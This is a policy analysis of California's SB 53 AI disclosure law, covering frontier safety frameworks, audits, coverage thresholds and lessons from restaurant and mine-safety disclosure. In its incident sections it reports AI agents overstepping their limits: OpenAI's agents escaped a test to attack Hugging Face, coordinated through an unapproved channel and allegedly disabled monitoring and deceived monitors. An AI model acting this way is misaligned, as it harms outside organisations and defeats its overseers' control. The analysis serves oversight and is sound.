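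A list of safeguards is less informative because it does not show whether they work. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. According to the California complaint described in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The full proposal includes the results of attacks like Rein's, but the four priorities do not, and they probably should.

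CalMatters reported that California's November recommendations would also require companies to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. Charnock and colleagues ask for a similar figure, but would keep it confidential where publication might intensify competition. That seems right, because officials can use the figure without rivals seeing it.

They also propose a separate report every 90 days, or sooner if a company's use of internal models changes significantly. Companies publish system cards only when they release a model, so the cards may miss internal work unrelated to the release. Nobody has yet defined a "significant" change precisely. One suggestion is to update the report whenever a change undermines the company's latest safety case, its structured argument that the risk is acceptable. If little has changed after 90 days, the company could mostly confirm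 the previous report.

Charnock and colleagues understate developers' incentives to mislead. They think these incentives are weak because developers' published frameworks create a written record that others can use against them. But the record helps only if someone discovers that it is false, and they concede that outsiders can hardly confirm a report without access to the internal models.

### Why vague promises are safer

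SB 53 penalizes a large developer for breaking its framework but sets no minimum for what the framework must promise. Suppose Larkfield makes 20 exact promises, such as retesting each model within 90 days, and has an independent 5 percent chance of breaking each one in a given year. It has a 64 percent chance of breaking at least one, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If its promises are instead vague, such as retesting "periodically, as appropriate", it can hardly break them, so it avoids almost all of the legal risk without making its models any safer. Critics could accuse OpenAI of breaking its framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex only because that framework contained commitments definite enough to break.

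The fine alone would not worry a company with $800 million in revenue, but bad publicity, or evidence that helps plaintiffs in other lawsuits, could cost it more. Companies therefore have a reason to be vague, though not an overwhelming one, because exact promises may also win the trust of business customers and regulators. The frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored were already vague before SB 53 took effect, so the Act did not create the problem.

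The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation goes further in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*. It argues that nothing in the Act stops a company from writing that it does essentially nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant, and that a company can drop a commitment by publishing a new policy. The Act's wording largely supports both points, although a company that did nothing would have to say so on its own website, under ten headings.

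The most direct remedy would be for the law to require, at minimum, a measurable threshold for each danger, a test, and an action that follows if the model crosses the threshold. Americans for Responsible Innovation would let a federal agency turn the industry's best practices into standards. New York's legislature passed a bill that required reasonable safeguards, but the version that takes effect in January follows SB 53. In their November 2026 report on putting SB 53 into practice, Singer, Bateman and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the early choices that will shape California's system for years.

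Developers may, however, do no more than the minimum required. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organizations tend to do only what they must when an assessment is required by law. Charnock and colleagues worry that their own proposals could have this effect. A detailed minimum may also keep a test in use after it has stopped being useful, as Anthropic's quick tests of biological knowledge have.

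Templates are a milder remedy. Larkfield would fill in separate boxes for the capability, the test, the threshold, the response, the deadline and the responsible executive. "As appropriate" in the deadline box would look weak beside a rival's "within 30 days". Charnock and colleagues suggest templates for internal-use reports, provided they are not too rigid. A template makes frameworks easier to compare, but a company can still enter a dangerously high threshold.

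Lawmakers could also demand better reasons for changes to safety frameworks. SB 53 already requires a justification, but gives the company 30 days to publish it. A stronger rule would make Larkfield publish a change before relying on it and state whether any existing model failed the old test but passes the new one. xAI's final framework omitted thresholds that Grok 4 had exceeded. A rule like this would have alerted readers to the omission, but only if it covered published drafts, because xAI never adopted a framework containing those thresholds.

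Treating small breaches leniently would also help. Illinois will ask auditors whether a company has "substantially complied", which allows for a missed date. If California courts impose low penalties for minor breaches that a company promptly admits, companies will risk less by making exact promises.

### Who would discover a false report?

Americans for Responsible Innovation complains that SB 53 has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their commitments. Enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Singer, Bateman and colleagues at Carnegie are more favourable, describing "trust but verify" as an approach that empowers government bodies to check companies' claims. The two positions are closer than they sound, because SB 53 lets the attorney general sue over a false claim but doesn't assign anyone to look for one, and Singer, Bateman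 and colleagues also want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. Americans for Responsible Innovation was mainly arguing against copying SB 53 into federal law, which Congress might take years to correct.

Suppose Larkfield publishes the results of a biological test it never ran. The four ways of checking differ in how likely they are to expose the lie.

| Method | What it can catch | What it is likely to miss |
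|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Problems the company knows about and is willing to admit | The invented test, and any danger the company has not looked for |
| Whistleblower | The invented test, if an employee knows about it and dares to report it | Problems that no employee has noticed |
| Official inquiry | Documents and testimony the company would not volunteer | Violations that arouse no suspicion, and facts the company resists handing over |
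| Independent audit | The missing test records, even if nobody has complained | Anything outside the audit's scope or hidden from the auditor |

Whistleblowers know where to look and relying on them costs little, but SB 53's special protections cover only some employees. The November recommendations would extend those protections to contractors and former employees, who have less to fear from a manager but may still worry about future work.

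California's suit against OpenAI illustrates the value and limits of an official inquiry. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If so, the inquiry roughly tripled the known number. But it began only after a public attack, and the state still lacks details. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. No court has tested the allegations, and OpenAI replied that it had published detailed technical and independent reports and would keep working with the attorney general.

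Developers can be audited before any scandal occurs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines an audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor must have deep, secure access to non-public information. The paper proposes four levels of assurance, from an audit of a system over a limited time to continuous checks that would work even if someone tried to deceive the auditor. In January 2026, even the best outside assessments lacked features that are normal in older industries, such as extensive use of non-public information.

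Access has improved since then. In November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Depending on the work, evaluators may see unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and may question the staff responsible. Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. The agreements are voluntary, however, and Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

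Six companies have promised outside audits in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026. The accord does not specify what auditors must test or who they will be (National Law Review, *Trump's AI Accord*). On 3 December the six companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to a White House statement quoted in Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). The companies may therefore hire auditors before they have the standards the auditors are supposed to check.

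### Objections to compulsory audits

Companies usually choose and pay their evaluators. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compared this to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could shop for the rating they wanted, Jefferson Public Radio reported. She wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a common fund, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. The November recommendations call for licensing auditors and considering whether officials should assign them. Auditors would give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, a repost of an Anadolu Agency article. Illinois, by contrast, will receive only a redacted report.

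The shortage of qualified evaluators is harder to fix than the way they are paid. O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues say that a proper evaluation may need experts in fields ranging from cybersecurity to mental health, and should examine incentives inside the company as well as the technology. Developers keep relying on the same few organizations. METR, for example, is one of OpenAI's four evaluators, has reviewed Anthropic's assessment of sabotage risk, and has examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

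Experts also move between companies and government. Tino Cuéllar, who helped lead the California Report and contributed to the Carnegie one, now works for Anthropic. Another member of the Carnegie writing group has joined the Office of Emergency Services, and one of the group's advisers, Dean Ball, is now at OpenAI. These moves do not imply misconduct, and some bring expertise to the state, but they leave fewer experts without ties to a developer or a regulator. So if many companies suddenly needed yearly audits, some would probably hire weak auditors.

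Cost matters most for smaller developers. If a thorough audit cost $5 million, an invented figure, it would take 1 percent of revenue for a company that earned $500 million but only 0.01 percent for one that earned $50 billion. Cost is therefore a reason to exempt smaller companies, but hardly the largest ones.

A bad audit may be worse than none if it reassures people without checking much. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but was apparently too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The organization also considers it notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what the assessor wants to know (*Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026*, 2026). Bauer-Kahan also fears testing for show, but thinks strong legal requirements can prevent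 it.

The objections are strongest against audits meant to certify a model as safe, and weaker against audits that check whether Larkfield ran the tests it described, used the right version of the model and redacted only what it had to. An auditor can check most of this from records and interviews. A law could require these narrower checks now and leave broader judgments until the methods improve. Jefferson Public Radio reported that more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators have signed a letter calling for evaluators to control what they publish and to have the same access as a company's own safety staff. Those conditions would be useful for either kind of audit.

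### Which developers should the rules cover?

A computing threshold like SB 53's has practical advantages, since a company can estimate the computing a model will need before training starts, and the threshold can cover a small firm with a powerful model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argued that laws should instead cover large AI companies as a whole. Its main example was OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, which performed better when given more computing power for each answer. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and coding, yet it almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations in training.

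Computing is also hard to count. Suppose Larkfield uses 8 × 10^25 operations for a model's main training, 1.5 × 10^25 for later rounds and 1 × 10^25 to generate artificial training data. The total is 1.05 × 10^26, just over the threshold, but leaving out the artificial data brings it down to 9.5 × 10^25, just under. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that states may answer such questions differently and that companies may design their training to stay below the line. As computing becomes cheaper, a fixed threshold will also cover many models no longer at the frontier.

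Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest using a company's yearly spending on AI research or its total computing instead. Either would be better than SB 53's revenue test at covering a laboratory that spends billions before it sells anything. But a company-based threshold could miss a small team that finds a cheap way to build a dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan counted only five to ten American firms at the frontier, and their approach works best while frontier models remain so expensive that few companies can build them. According to Mondaq, the California Report recommended considering several factors, including a model's capabilities and its number of commercial users, and updating the thresholds over time.

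A law could cover any developer that exceeds either a computing threshold or a spending threshold. This would include some harmless companies. Publishing a framework and reporting incidents would cost them little, but adding a yearly audit would cost them much more, so the audit duty should have a higher threshold.

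## What did disclosure law reveal during the incidents of 2026?

Within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a watchdog group made a specific accusation against OpenAI based on documents that the law requires companies to publish. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the public learned about the attack from Hugging Face, from OpenAI's announcements and later from a state lawsuit under two older laws. SB 53's confidential incident reports added nothing that the public could see.

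### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework, the company's frontier AI framework. OpenAI was therefore treating it as a model that might help someone do serious harm by hacking.

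Days later the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking that framework, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. The framework requires extra safeguards for models with high cyber risk, to prevent them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

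OpenAI said a model needed the safeguards only if it combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods), and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" but said it had clarified the meaning in the model's system card. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the text did not look ambiguous to him.

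If the Midas Project's reading is right, the high cyber rating alone means that OpenAI broke its framework. Under OpenAI's reading, the answer also depends on whether the model was autonomous, which OpenAI admits it has no definitive way to measure. It relied instead on proxy tests and its own experts' judgment. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

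Much then depends on who has the burden of proof. Under a cautious safety plan, a developer would apply the safeguards whenever tests could not rule out autonomy. In court, however, the attorney general would presumably have to prove that OpenAI had broken its framework, so the lack of a good test would help the company.

OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by formally adopting the narrower rule before the release and publishing the change with its reasons. It could then apparently have released the same model with the same safeguards and complied with the law. A sentence in a system card may not count as such a change. If a court agreed with the Midas Project about the wording, OpenAI's good faith might not help it much, because the Act excuses reasonable statements made in good faith but contains no similar excuse for failing to follow the framework.

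The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but would not confirm or deny an investigation. No penalty appears to have followed. The Midas Project had found an apparent mismatch by reading two public documents, which is how SB 53's drafters hoped outsiders would use them. But those documents did not show how autonomous the model was or what precautions OpenAI had taken but not described.

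### The attack on Hugging Face

In July the public had no document to compare with events. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, its agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, during tests of hacking ability. *'Autonomous' Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (Lecher, 2026) reports that about 700 agents took part without human direction and compromised some of OpenAI's own systems as well as Hugging Face's. METR, which investigated independently, concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring worked, which corrects the simpler account that they wanted to steal the answers.

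Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's report, the company worked out on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out. It told the public the next day.

Disclosure on that day would have met every general deadline that American legislators have set or considered. Counted from 20 July, California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 4 August, New York's 72-hour deadline on 23 July, and the 48-hour deadline that California's expert group has proposed on 22 July. A California State Assembly committee analysis described the 15 days as running from the incident itself, which would have put the deadline on 28 July. A shorter deadline would not have led to earlier disclosure, because the delay occurred before OpenAI knew it had anything to report.

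The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped the test environment and were misusing other organizations' resources. It also alleges that, by OpenAI's account, the company learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack.

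If these allegations are true, the event that starts a reporting deadline could matter more than the deadline's length. California's deadline starts at discovery, and a warning that nobody read probably doesn't count as one. New York's can start as soon as the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. New York officials could therefore argue that the deadline had started if OpenAI's staff had read the earlier warnings and dismissed them. That would be difficult to argue under either law if nobody had opened the log containing the warnings.

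Monitoring is weak elsewhere too. METR has told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they are testing, or on written instructions to restrain them (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). In August OpenAI promised more isolated sandboxes, tighter limits on internet access and more computing power for monitoring its models' written reasoning. These measures might shorten the next delay, but SB 53 does not require them.

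### Did California's law require a report?

SB 53 requires developers to report an alarming event only if it fits one of the Act's four kinds of critical safety incident.

| Kind of incident | What fits the July attack | What is missing or doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals, accesses or alters a frontier model's weights, causing death or injury | The state alleges that OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to critical company systems | Any sign that they reached the weights or that anyone was hurt |
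| A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm | The agents carried out a cyberattack without human direction | Harm on the scale of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
| A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | OpenAI lost control of its agents | Death or injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this | The agents worked around controls | Deception of OpenAI, and proof of materially increased catastrophic risk |

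The first and third kinds do not apply because nobody is known to have died or been injured. The second is slightly more arguable, but it does not seem to apply either. The Act defines a catastrophic risk by the size of the harm, and the harm here was small and mainly to one company's servers. A lawyer could still argue that such a risk had begun to materialize when hundreds of agents attacked another company.

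The remaining question is whether the agents deceived OpenAI. According to the Los Angeles Times, OpenAI said the attack was evidence that capable agents could "work around technical controls" and "collaborate through unapproved channels". METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not approved. Using such a board gets around a control but does not necessarily involve lying to the company. The Associated Press reported that the attorney general accuses OpenAI's models more generally of concealing their misbehaviour and trying to deceive monitors. If investigators found that agents had hidden or falsified evidence during this attack, OpenAI would have a weaker case for not reporting it.

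OpenAI might answer that the episode happened inside a test, but the Act excludes deception only if the test was designed to provoke it, and this one was designed to measure hacking. The company could also deny that the attack demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The state could fairly reply that a model that can break out of a test and attack a third party for two and a half days could presumably do the same to a more dangerous target.

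On the most natural reading of the law, the attack was therefore probably not reportable. The official who spoke to legislators in August also said it fell below the threshold. The public does not know whether OpenAI sent a confidential report anyway, and the state's anonymized annual summary is unlikely to show whether it did.

Another episode may fit the deception clause better. If one of the internal agents OpenAI described in October deceptively disabled monitoring during ordinary work, the exclusion for tests would not apply. OpenAI would then have had to decide whether the behaviour materially increased catastrophic risk. The public does not know what it decided, or whether the Office of Emergency Services has asked.

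The July incident may have been reportable under European rules. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, calls for developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a covered model even if nobody is hurt. One of the two models in the July test was already public but the other was not, which could make it harder to determine whether the Code applied. Any report to the AI Office would be confidential.

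### The other intrusions

OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack an "unprecedented cyber incident" when it announced it. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said on 2 August that he thought it was the first time something so autonomous had carried out such an attack (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). Both statements may have been sincere, but California now alleges that OpenAI's models had obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*). Although the July attack may still have been unprecedented in scale, it was apparently not the first time that OpenAI's models had entered someone else's systems.

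The known dates are uneven:

| Incident | When it happened | When OpenAI discovered it | When the public learned of it | What prompted disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July, after Hugging Face had told it of the attack | 16 July from Hugging Face; 21 July from OpenAI | The victim's choice, then OpenAI's |
| Access to non-public data on Australian government websites | June | Unclear | By 16 November, when California sued | Unclear; the lawsuit describes it |
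| Unexpected activity on websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and Census Bureau | Unclear | During a review of model activity | Late September | OpenAI's choice, after the review |
| More than 80 losses of control during testing, possibly including incidents above | Various dates | Unclear | Some earlier; the total on 16 November | OpenAI's choice for some; the state's investigation for the total |

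The Australian row shows the longest delay that can be estimated. If the public first heard of the intrusion through the lawsuit, the delay was at least four and a half months, but OpenAI or the Australian authorities may have disclosed it earlier. The complaint also mentions attacks on foreign government databases containing sensitive health information, which may be the same events.

OpenAI disclosed its agents' activity on the American government websites after reviewing unexpected behaviour by its models (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). The agency that owned a website might have seen only strange traffic, but OpenAI could connect that traffic with its own tests. A law would miss many such cases if it relied on victims to report them, or if it relied on developers who did not search their records.

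OpenAI has since created a framework for identifying when agents act against the company's instructions or goals, its spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press. A consistent definition could prevent staff from calling the same behaviour an incident in one project and harmless in another, and would help outsiders compare the number of incidents from year to year. However, OpenAI can choose how broad the definition is and what it does with the results. If it promised in its Preparedness Framework to disclose such events, SB 53 would require it to keep that promise until it changed the framework. A promise in a separate policy would probably remain voluntary, though the company still could not mislead the public about catastrophic risk.

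California defines a reportable incident much more narrowly than OpenAI defines a loss of control. Most of the 80 or more events OpenAI counted would not be reportable unless someone was hurt or a model had practised serious deception. The state's first annual summary could therefore list few incidents or none, even though OpenAI lost control of agents dozens of times during the year it covers.

Dropping the requirement of death or injury from SB 53's third kind of incident would close much of this gap, but it would also bring in trivial cases, such as an agent that opens a forbidden website and stops. A better rule might cover any loss of control in which a model enters an outside organization's systems without permission, gains administrator-level access or disables monitoring. OpenAI would have had to report the July attack under such a rule, even though nobody was injured. Smaller events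 could go into a quarterly table.

### Letters and subpoenas

States pressed OpenAI directly instead of waiting for SB 53's incident channel. After the attack, a coalition of 15 demanded transparency and accountability from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. New York's and Illinois's disclosure laws had not yet taken effect, and most states had no comparable law. A joint letter could embarrass OpenAI into answering, but could not by itself compel the company to hand over records.

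According to Lecher, Bonta announced a formal investigation in September. At the end of the month he served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information. The California Attorney General's announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), described a wider inquiry into the company's models and said the state was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California law. OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information about the incident and the steps it had taken since.

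By November, OpenAI had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but Bonta complained that the company still refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. According to his complaint, the few dozen messages to outsiders that OpenAI had handed over described selected incidents only in general terms.

IBTimes UK points out that the figure of 80 incidents comes from OpenAI's own reports of lost control and does not represent 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", which could suggest 79 similar attacks, but some cases may have been minor. Without dates, causes and consequences, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI had 80 small problems or several disasters it narrowly avoided.

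Even a bare total was useful, because the state could compare the company's answers with it. The state might never have asked for the total if the agents had chosen a less prominent target and nobody had noticed.

### The lawsuit of 16 November

Bonta sued OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company's nonprofit and for-profit arms (AFP, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*, 2026). He alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, removed protections that it uses in its public products, and put the models in an environment with exploitable flaws. He rejects the view of the attack as a science-fiction story about "rogue" machines. He also alleges that OpenAI was meanwhile assuring the public that it kept such tests under strict control and constant oversight.

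The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisance, but not SB 53. Press reports describe only those two claims. SB 53 could still enter the case indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and the state can base a claim of unlawful practice on the breach of another statute. According to IBTimes UK, the unfair-competition claim concerns misleading statements about safety and unauthorized access to other organizations' systems.

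Some of the allegations resemble breaches of duties under SB 53. Bonta says OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its internal policies. But an internal policy may not be part of the published framework that SB 53 makes binding, and a false claim about a sandbox may not concern catastrophic risk as the Act defines it. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state does not have to link a false statement to 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

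The choice of law also affects what a judge can order. SB 53 provides for penalties, but in this case Bonta wants injunctions that would change how OpenAI works, the return of money acquired through unfair competition, and the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct. If he wins, a court may have to say what safe testing requires of OpenAI. A judge would then have set something like a safety standard for one company, although California's legislators had decided to rely mainly on disclosure.

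The penalties are harder to compare. California seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves. If a court treated each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the two named defendants would owe a total of $400,000, less than half the maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53. If it instead counted each customer reached by a misleading statement, and there were a million of them, each defendant could owe $2.5 billion. Neither calculation is a prediction, but what the court counts as a violation could affect the total far more than the amount per violation.

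Bonta may have relied on older laws because violations of them were easier to prove or because they better suited the orders he wanted, so his claims don't show that he thinks OpenAI complied with SB 53. They do suggest that SB 53 was not, by itself, the obvious way to deal with the most prominent AI incident of its first year. The state needed other legal remedies in this case, which the Act leaves in place.

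The nuisance claim may be difficult because a public nuisance in California must affect a community or a considerable number of people, and the best-known victim is a single company. Bonta answers that any service connected to the internet could be at risk next time, and that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from a developer's experiments. The state says this potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. OpenAI could respond that exposing everyone to a risk is different from injuring them, and that it has already strengthened its safeguards. This response would be more convincing if OpenAI had given the state a full list of what went wrong.

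OpenAI has publicly replied that it has responded transparently and that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Bonta has given some support to the claim that the problem extends beyond OpenAI. In September he and other attorneys general urged Congress to act, citing reports of critical cyber safety incidents at several frontier companies, according to the California Attorney General. If other developers had similar failures, that would be a reason to investigate them too, but it would not establish that OpenAI's tests were safe. No court has ruled on the allegations.

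The case may also change what companies are willing to publish. Bonta uses OpenAI's disclosures against it, including its October report about agents that could disable monitoring and a research paper from the following month that found more capable models are harder to supervise. Another developer's lawyers could decide that not publishing such papers is safer, though they would have to consider that Bonta attacks OpenAI at least as strongly for what it withheld. A legislature could make disclosure less legally risky by treating a prompt and complete incident report as a reason for a lower penalty. SB 53 already ties penalties to the severity of the violation, but it does not expressly reward companies for reporting more than the law requires.

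## Have disclosure rules in other industries changed behaviour and lasted?

SB 53 has been in force for less than a year and applies to only a few companies, so nobody can yet measure whether it makes frontier AI safer. Older disclosure rules offer better evidence. Economists have studied what happened after American governments made restaurants display hygiene grades, mining companies report safety violations to investors, factories reveal their toxic emissions, and hospitals reveal how many heart patients died. Some of these rules changed behaviour, but the change in hospitals probably harmed patients, and the most famous success may have been partly a coincidence.

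### Who has to react?

The policy scholars Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil set out an influential theory of disclosure in *Full Disclosure* (2007). A company publishes a fact, users take it into account in their decisions, and the company notices their response and changes its behaviour. This cycle can break at any step. A diner who sees a poor hygiene grade in a restaurant's window can eat elsewhere, but she will probably never look up an inspection report on a government website. If she does stay away, the owner has to realize that hygiene was the reason, or he may cut his prices instead of cleaning the kitchen.

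Fung, Graham and Weil think disclosure works best when the information fits into decisions people already make and reaches them at the right moment. Companies must also be able to see how people respond and gain something by improving.

The same theory explains why some schemes improve over time and others decay. A few companies bear most of the burden of disclosure and know exactly what they lose by it, while many users share the benefits and may hardly notice them. Companies therefore have more reason to weaken a scheme than any single user has to defend it. A scheme is more likely to gain in coverage, accuracy and use if organized groups, such as unions or campaigners, rely on the information and demand more of it. It also helps if some of the disclosing companies compare well with the others and so benefit from stricter rules. A scandal can give both groups an opportunity to strengthen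 the scheme.

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider are much more pessimistic. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) they argue that disclosure usually fails because too many things have to go right. Lawmakers must choose the right facts, companies must present them clearly, and readers must notice them, understand them and act on them. If each of these five steps had an independent 80 percent chance of success, all five would succeed only about a third of the time. They think shorter notices help little, because the decision is still complicated and readers still have many other notices to read. Lawmakers keep choosing disclosure because it costs the government little and offends few people.

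Ben-Shahar and Schneider write mainly about ordinary people making unfamiliar decisions, such as borrowers signing a mortgage. Their argument is weaker when applied to documents written for specialists.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display a grade from their health inspections, and the rule took effect on 16 January 1998. Inspectors had been visiting restaurants for years, so the main change was that customers could now see the results.

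In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie (2003) found that restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles raised inspection scores by about 5 percent. Before the grades, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to its hygiene score. Afterwards, a restaurant with an A earned about 5 percent more than it would have with a B. They also compared hospital admissions for food-related illness in Los Angeles with those in the rest of California, and with admissions for other digestive disorders, which cleaner kitchens should not affect. They concluded that the grades had reduced food-related admissions by 20 percent.

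Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, write that Fung, Graham and Weil made restaurant grades their model of good disclosure based only on the Los Angeles evidence. Even Ben-Shahar and Schneider at one point called the grades an effective "emblem of simplification", though they later doubted the 20 percent figure. Nearly 30 other jurisdictions adopted restaurant grading, and officials or commentators cited the fall in illness in 61 percent of the debates that Ho and colleagues identified.

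Ho and colleagues then collected many more years of data and found a different explanation. A large salmonella outbreak, apparently caused by contamination at a single egg ranch, had hit Southern California in the mid-1990s and was fading when restaurant grading began. The table gives their figures for reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people in Los Angeles County and in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants.

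| Year | Los Angeles County | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (grades begin in Los Angeles) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

In 1998 the rate fell by 20 percent in Los Angeles and by 41 percent in Orange County. Ho and colleagues applied Jin and Leslie's method to the Southern California counties outside Los Angeles, as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998, and found an equally large "effect" even though the grades did not exist.

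Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that the decline in Los Angeles was still pronounced compared with central and northern California. They conceded that it was insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California, but suggested that the Los Angeles rule might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. This could have happened if, for instance, restaurant chains cleaned up all their branches, but it cannot explain why cases were already falling before 1998. The end of the outbreak and the egg producers' new safety measures could explain the fall in both Los Angeles and the neighbouring counties.

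Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on revenue and inspection scores, so customers probably did respond to the grades, and restaurants did get higher scores. It is unproven that fewer people fell ill as a result. The higher scores may also partly reflect leniency. The Transparency Policy Project, which generally favours the grades, notes some evidence that inspectors became less strict over time, as well as grade inflation in San Diego. *Fudging the Nudge*, which covers more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, also describes flaws in how grading works in practice.

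### Mine-safety records for investors

The evidence from mining is stronger. Since 2000 the US Mine Safety and Health Administration has published its inspectors' findings online, but few people visit its website. In April 2010 a disaster at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded with a provision in the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about banks and financial markets. The provision required mine owners that report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial-markets regulator, to include their safety records in their quarterly and annual financial reports, and to tell investors within four business days if an inspector found an imminent danger.

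The provision changed where people could read the information without adding any, which gave researchers an unusual opportunity to study the effect of making it easier to find. *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared the mines of the 151 companies under the new rule with mines whose owners did not report to the SEC. It estimated that the rule reduced safety citations per hour of inspection by 11 percent and injuries by 13 percent. A revised version appeared in an accounting journal the following year.

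The improvement raised labour costs. In coal mines, where the researchers could measure output reliably, workers produced less per hour, which added costs equal to about 0.9 percent of revenue. One would expect this if companies were working more carefully, rather than finding ways to receive fewer citations.

Investors seem to have provided some of the pressure. After companies reported an imminent danger in a financial filing, their share prices fell by an average of 0.41 percent, or about $20 million for a company worth $5 billion. Mutual funds also reduced their holdings, especially funds that promised to invest responsibly. Both reactions were stronger when the danger appeared in a filing as well as on the government website. According to *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, a summary from Chicago Booth, where three of the researchers worked, investors may not have known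 about the website or may have found its data hard to use.

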